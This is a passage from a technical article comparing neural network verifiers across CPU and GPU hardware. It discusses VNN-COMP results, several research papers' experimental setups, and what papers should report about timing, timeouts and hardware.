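Algorithms and coverage account for many of the gaps described so far, but engineering effort is harder to measure. The α,β-CROWN team lists nine members for 2026 and thanks five other people who worked on the verifier that year, while SuperSimple and Agate each had one developer. A larger team can support more layer types and find more bugs. But Vibecheck placed second after two months of development, which suggests that team size and code age are becoming poor guides to a verifier's quality.

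Teams also tune their verifiers to different degrees. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning for the competition's benchmarks. Agate's developer changed only the batch size, reducing it for large models. NNV's team chose its methods separately for each benchmark, and in 2021 nnenum's developer adjusted some of its time limits specifically for ACAS Xu. A carefully tuned verifier can beat an untuned one, whichever of them runs on a GPU.

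The benchmarks are not neutral either, because entrants propose many of them and vote on which to include in the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed at least five of the 24 in 2026. On one of these, about the stability of a flight controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties. Nothing suggests that the team chose its benchmarks to hurt rivals. Developers naturally propose problems that interest them and that their own tools can handle, so the benchmarks may come to suit GPUs better as more entrants use GPUs.

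Because teams choose their own machines, the difference in results between GPU and CPU verifiers would overstate how much a GPU helps an average verifier, even if everything else were equal.

### Running one verifier on both machines

Running the same version of a verifier with the same settings on both machines would remove these differences. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and SuperSimple could all be tested this way, since their teams say the tools run on either a CPU or a GPU.

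The two machines also differ in CPU and memory, so this comparison would measure the value of renting a GPU instead of more CPU cores. To measure the effect of the GPU alone, the experimenters could run the verifier on the g5.8xlarge with and without the GPU.

Using identical settings on the GPU and the CPU could make the CPU look slower than it has to be, because a batch of several hundred subproblems may suit a GPU but be a poor choice for a CPU. The experimenters could add a second CPU run with settings tuned for the CPU. The difference between the two CPU runs would show how much of the apparent hardware effect came from tuning.

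They should also publish the running times, because the number of solved instances can fail to show a large effect. α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds on instance 65 of ACAS Xu, one of the harder ones in the table above. It could run eight times slower and still finish within the 116-second limit, with no change in its score. A slowdown would be more likely to change the score on benchmarks such as CIFAR-100, where even the best verifiers leave instances unsolved.

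Such an experiment would be cheap. One complete run of the 2026 regular track would cost at most about $324 on the g5.8xlarge and $406 on the m5.16xlarge at 2022 prices, excluding startup time. SuperSimple would be the easiest verifier to start with because it has no branching strategy to tune. Testing α,β-CROWN would be more informative because it has won with a GPU, and its results without one would show how much of its lead depends on the hardware.

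## How research papers handle unequal hardware

VNN-COMP has to provide machines for every kind of verifier, but researchers who publish a new verifier only have to compare it with a few others. They often use whatever hardware their laboratory owns. Some run all the verifiers on one workstation, some quote published times for other verifiers that were measured on a different machine, and some report results for CPU and GPU verifiers separately.

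### One workstation for every verifier

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, compared their verifier NeuralSAT with α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, nnenum and two versions of Marabou. They ran every program on a workstation with a 64-core AMD Threadripper CPU, 128 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 4090 GPU. They used the scripts from the 2022 competition, so each rival verifier ran with the settings its developers had chosen. They ran each instance three times and took the median.

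The competition's time limits did not suit the machine the researchers used, so they tried several others. They settled on 1,800 seconds for a new benchmark and 900 seconds for the rest, which let the verifiers do about as well as in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved 452 properties, NeuralSAT 411, MN-BaB 367, nnenum 228 and the better version of Marabou 173.

In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT, on a machine with the same specification. They chose in the same way a time limit of 900 seconds for every instance, noting that the competition had used several types of machine.

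Using a single workstation removes the differences between machines, but it favours verifiers that use both the CPU and the GPU, such as NeuralSAT, which computes bounds on the GPU for large benchmarks and also calls Gurobi. At the competition, a team gives up half the virtual CPUs to get a GPU. On this workstation, a GPU verifier also has all 64 cores, four times as many physical cores as on the competition's g5.8xlarge. nnenum and Marabou have only twice as many as on the m5.16xlarge, and the GPU is idle while they run.

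The RTX 4090 is also a gaming card, with about five times the V100's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic but only about a sixth of its peak speed in 64-bit. If MN-BaB used 64-bit numbers in these experiments, as it did on some benchmarks in the 2022 competition, the card may explain part of the gap between it and NeuralSAT. The description of the experiments does not state the precision.

Choosing time limits to match earlier scores is a reasonable check that the rival verifiers are working properly, but one limit cannot correct for differences between several machines. If a GPU verifier runs three times as fast on the workstation as it did in the competition, and a CPU verifier runs twice as fast, any common limit gives the GPU verifier 50% more computation relative to the CPU verifier than it had under a common limit in the competition. NeuralSAT did not enter the 2022 competition, so it had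 no earlier score to match. A graph of instances solved against time for every verifier would let readers apply their own limit.

The choice of instances can also depend on the machine. For the new benchmark in the NeuralSAT paper, Duong and colleagues removed instances that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. This makes sense for testing a search method on hard problems, but it also removes the instances on which a CPU verifier would have had the best chance of keeping up. The researchers also left out VeriNet, which came second in 2021 on a CPU, because they could not get a licence for the solver it needs.

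The VeriStable experiments show how closely an algorithm's value can depend on parallel computing. VeriStable adds three features to NeuralSAT. It looks for ReLUs that have become stable within a subproblem and so need no split, it processes many subproblems in parallel, and it sometimes restarts the search while keeping what it has learned. On 51 hard instances, the solved counts were:

| Version | Instances solved |
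|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 |
| With the stability check | 6 |
| With parallel search | 14 |
| With both | 38 |
| With both and restarts | 48 |

The stability check helped a sequential search solve two more instances and a parallel search solve 24 more. The twelvefold improvement over NeuralSAT therefore depends on hardware that can process many subproblems at once. VeriStable ran with its degree of parallelism set to 4,000, which may be too high for a smaller GPU.

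VeriStable also finished ahead of α,β-CROWN overall, though both proved 392 properties on the established benchmarks. Almost all of VeriStable's lead came from the 51 hard instances, of which α,β-CROWN solved 40. The default settings for α,β-CROWN did poorly on those instances, so Duong and colleagues used settings from a similar benchmark. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap further.

### Published times from a faster machine

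Researchers cannot always rerun a competing verifier. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) had this problem when evaluating PV in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. PV computes bounds on a probability, such as the probability that a network's output is unsafe when its inputs follow a given distribution. It splits the input range into boxes, uses CROWN to find boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and computes the bounds from the probabilities of these boxes.

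PV's developers ran it on a desktop with 32 gigabytes of memory, no GPU and an Intel i7-4820K, a four-core processor from 2013. The code for one rival, SpaceScanner, was not public, and another, ProVe_SLR, took a lot of computation to run. They quoted published times for both, arguing that the comparison was faithful because the rivals had run on more powerful hardware.

This argument can be written as an inequality. Call the weaker machine A and the stronger one B. The new verifier takes t_new(A) on the weaker machine, and the old one took t_old(B) on the stronger. If the old verifier would run no faster on A than on B, then t_old(A) ≥ t_old(B), and so

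t_old(A) / t_new(A) ≥ t_old(B) / t_new(A).

The ratio of the two known times is therefore a lower limit on the speedup that a fair test on machine A would find. SpaceScanner took an average of 33 minutes per problem and PV took 21 seconds, so PV should be at least about 94 times as fast on the desktop for the same tasks.

The condition is that B runs the old program faster, which a more powerful machine may not do. A server with 64 slow cores can do more total work than an old desktop and still take longer to run a program that uses one core. This distinction hardly matters for SpaceScanner, because the desktop would have to run it 94 times as fast as the original machine to cancel PV's advantage. If the ratio were 1.5, a reader would need to know the processors and how many cores each program used.

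The argument applies only when the new verifier wins on the weaker machine. If it loses there, it might still win on equal hardware. If it wins on the stronger machine, as GPUPoly did against DeepPoly, the hardware may explain part of the win.

The tasks must also be the same, or at least equally hard. SpaceScanner's test perturbed 25 inputs to an ACAS Xu network, but the training data were not public, so Boetius and colleagues sampled 25 inputs of their own. PV's times on the resulting 125 problems had a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209, so difficulty varied a lot. But even on the slowest problem, PV took only about a tenth of SpaceScanner's average time, so the different inputs are unlikely to explain the gap.

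The comparison with ProVe_SLR is weaker because ProVe_SLR calculates an exact figure and PV calculates a range. For one ACAS Xu network, ProVe_SLR took 8 hours and 46 minutes to calculate that exactly 1.43% of the inputs break a safety property. After one hour, PV had shown that the share was between 1.12% and 1.75%. This range is enough for someone who needs to know that the share is below 2%. PV ran on a slower processor, but its result does not show that it would find the exact figure sooner than ProVe_SLR.

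The researchers reran a third rival, FairSquare, on their own desktop. On the problems that both programs solved within 15 minutes, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. This speedup is smaller than the one over SpaceScanner, but measuring it required no assumptions about hardware. The result also shows that a verifier based on bound propagation can do well on an old CPU, though not how much PV would gain from a GPU.

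### Separate results for CPUs and GPUs

König's 2025 Leiden University thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, reports a much larger study of 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The verifiers had to determine whether each network's answer was stable under small changes to each of 100 images, a total of 7,900 instances. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

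Five of the verifiers ran on CPUs: BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet. Each run had one core of an Intel Xeon E5-2683, 3 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 3,600 seconds. Three ran on a GTX 1080 Ti GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB, which belongs to the OVAL framework. They had the same time limit but no limit on main memory. All eight ran with their default settings, which a new user would probably keep.

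König analyses CPU and GPU verifiers separately as well as together, because GPUs usually cost more and a CPU machine can run a separate instance on every core. The next table shows the separate results side by side. It leaves out 500 instances on networks with pooling layers. The CPU verifiers solved 5 of these instances and the GPU verifiers solved 192.

| Networks | Instances | Best CPU verifier | Any CPU verifier | Best GPU verifier | Any GPU verifier |
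|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 1,913 | 2,247 (α,β-CROWN) | 2,308 |
| MNIST, tanh | 600 | 556 (VeriNet) | 556 | 319 (α,β-CROWN) | 319 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 600 | 581 (VeriNet) | 581 | 306 (α,β-CROWN) | 307 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 915 (Neurify) | 972 | 2,332 (BaDNB) | 2,364 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 600 | 0 | 0 | 497 (α,β-CROWN) | 497 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 0 | 538 (α,β-CROWN) | 547 |

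With the pooling networks included, the CPU verifiers together solved 3,055 MNIST instances and the GPU verifiers 3,062, so GPUs gave almost no overall advantage on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the GPU verifiers were far ahead, solving 3,472 instances to the CPU verifiers' 972.

VeriNet led on tanh and sigmoid networks, which use smooth curves instead of ReLUs, even though it had only one CPU core. α,β-CROWN took an average of 1.2 seconds on the tanh instances it solved. It had an hour for each instance, so its method or default settings probably limited its results more than its speed did.

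The GPU verifiers' lead on CIFAR-10 also has causes other than hardware. On the ReLU networks, they found 2,262 counterexamples and 102 proofs, while the CPU verifiers found 946 and 26. Counterexamples make up about 95% of the difference, and at the 2026 competition SuperSimple found most of the known counterexamples without a GPU. The split between counterexamples and proofs is approximate because some verifiers did not return counterexamples by default, and König counted those answers as proofs.

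Software differences also affected the results. The CPU verifiers ran through DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into each verifier's format, and DNNV's version of VeriNet was out of date. Neurify could not read the input format of many MNIST networks, which accounts for most of the MNIST instances it missed. The GPU verifiers ran as their developers had released them.

An hour on a GPU machine costs far more than an hour on one CPU core, so the equal time limits also gave each GPU run a much larger budget. This is a good reason not to rank all eight verifiers by solved instances alone.

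### How the leading verifiers complement one another

König also measures how much each verifier adds to a group. A verifier's marginal contribution is the number of instances that the group could not solve without it. Its Shapley value is the number of instances it adds when the verifiers join the group one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

The GPU results on MNIST ReLU networks show why both measures are useful. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, 2,247, but its marginal contribution was zero because MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved every one of them. Its Shapley value takes account of all six orders in which the three verifiers can join:

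| When α,β-CROWN joins | Number of orders | Instances it adds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2,247 |
| Second, after MN-BaB | 1 | 197 |
| Second, after BaDNB | 1 | 1,102 |
| Last | 2 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had the highest average of the three, about 966, so it was the best single choice. But adding it to the other two would not have solved any more instances.

On CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, BaDNB solved 504 more instances than α,β-CROWN, although it had solved 1,059 fewer on MNIST. It also solved 250 CIFAR-10 instances that neither of the other two GPU verifiers solved. All three ran on the same type of GPU, so their hardware cannot explain the reversal.

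König concludes that the leading verifiers strongly complement one another, but the practical gain from combining them on a CPU varies. Splitting the time on each MNIST ReLU instance equally between VeriNet and nnenum would solve 1,817 instances, only 18 (about 1%) more than VeriNet solved alone. On CIFAR-10, splitting the time between Neurify and VeriNet would solve 963, about 5% more than the 915 Neurify solved alone.

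### What a paper must report

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compare a new version of NNV with MathWorks' AI Verification Library (AIVL). They give the processor (a 24-core Intel i9-285K), the memory, the GPU (an RTX 5090) and the MATLAB release. They do not state how many threads each program used, the numerical precision or whether the times include startup. They mention GPU acceleration for NNV3's probabilistic method but not for the comparison with AIVL, so that comparison may not have used the GPU.

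Such omissions are common. The descriptions of the NeuralSAT and VeriStable experiments and the main account of PV's set-up lack the same three details. König gives the number of cores for each CPU run, but not the precision or the treatment of startup. Readers may find some of this information in published code.

One of the NNV3 comparisons shows how much a missing detail can matter. On a small image classifier, both programs proved all 25 instances at each size of perturbation. At the smallest size, AIVL took 10.29 seconds and NNV3 took 6.13. Whether NNV3 was really faster at verification depends on how much of each time was startup. The 5 seconds in this table are an assumption:

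| Startup included in the times | AIVL without startup | NNV3 without startup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.29 s | 6.13 s | NNV3 is 1.7 times as fast |
| 5 s for both | 5.29 s | 1.13 s | NNV3 is 4.7 times as fast |
| 5 s for AIVL only | 5.29 s | 6.13 s | NNV3 takes 16% longer |

All three results fit the published times. AIVL's time stayed close to 10.3 seconds at every perturbation size. This could be due to a fixed startup time, or to its method, DeepPoly, which does much the same arithmetic regardless of perturbation size. The paper also doesn't make clear whether each time covers one image or all 25.

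How a study counts timeouts can change an average even more. NNV3's exact method reached the 900-second limit on 9 of 20 ACAS Xu instances, yet Tumlin and colleagues report an average of 58 seconds. That average must exclude the timeouts, because those nine runs alone would add 405 seconds to it. If the 58 seconds are the average of the other 11 runs, counting each timeout as 900 seconds would raise the figure to about 437. König counts unsolved instances at the full time limit, so average times from the two studies are not comparable.

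A paper should state what its running times include and how it treats timeouts. It should also give the exact processor and GPU, the cores and precision each verifier used, and how many runs shared the machine. It must report the number of instances solved beside the times. For example, on the same 20 ACAS Xu instances, AIVL took an average of 0.06 seconds and NNV3's approximate method took 0.69, but AIVL proved none of the properties and NNV3 proved ten.

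Results also depend on the software version. On the NeuralSAT workstation, the 2021 version of Marabou proved 138 ACAS Xu properties and the 2022 version proved 97. A paper that reported the 2022 result without giving the version would make constraint solving on a CPU look much weaker than the 2021 result does.

Researchers who claim that their algorithm is faster should also run their GPU verifier on a CPU, as Xu and colleagues did in *Fast and Complete*. The other measurements can make a speedup reproducible, but they cannot show how much of it would remain without the GPU.
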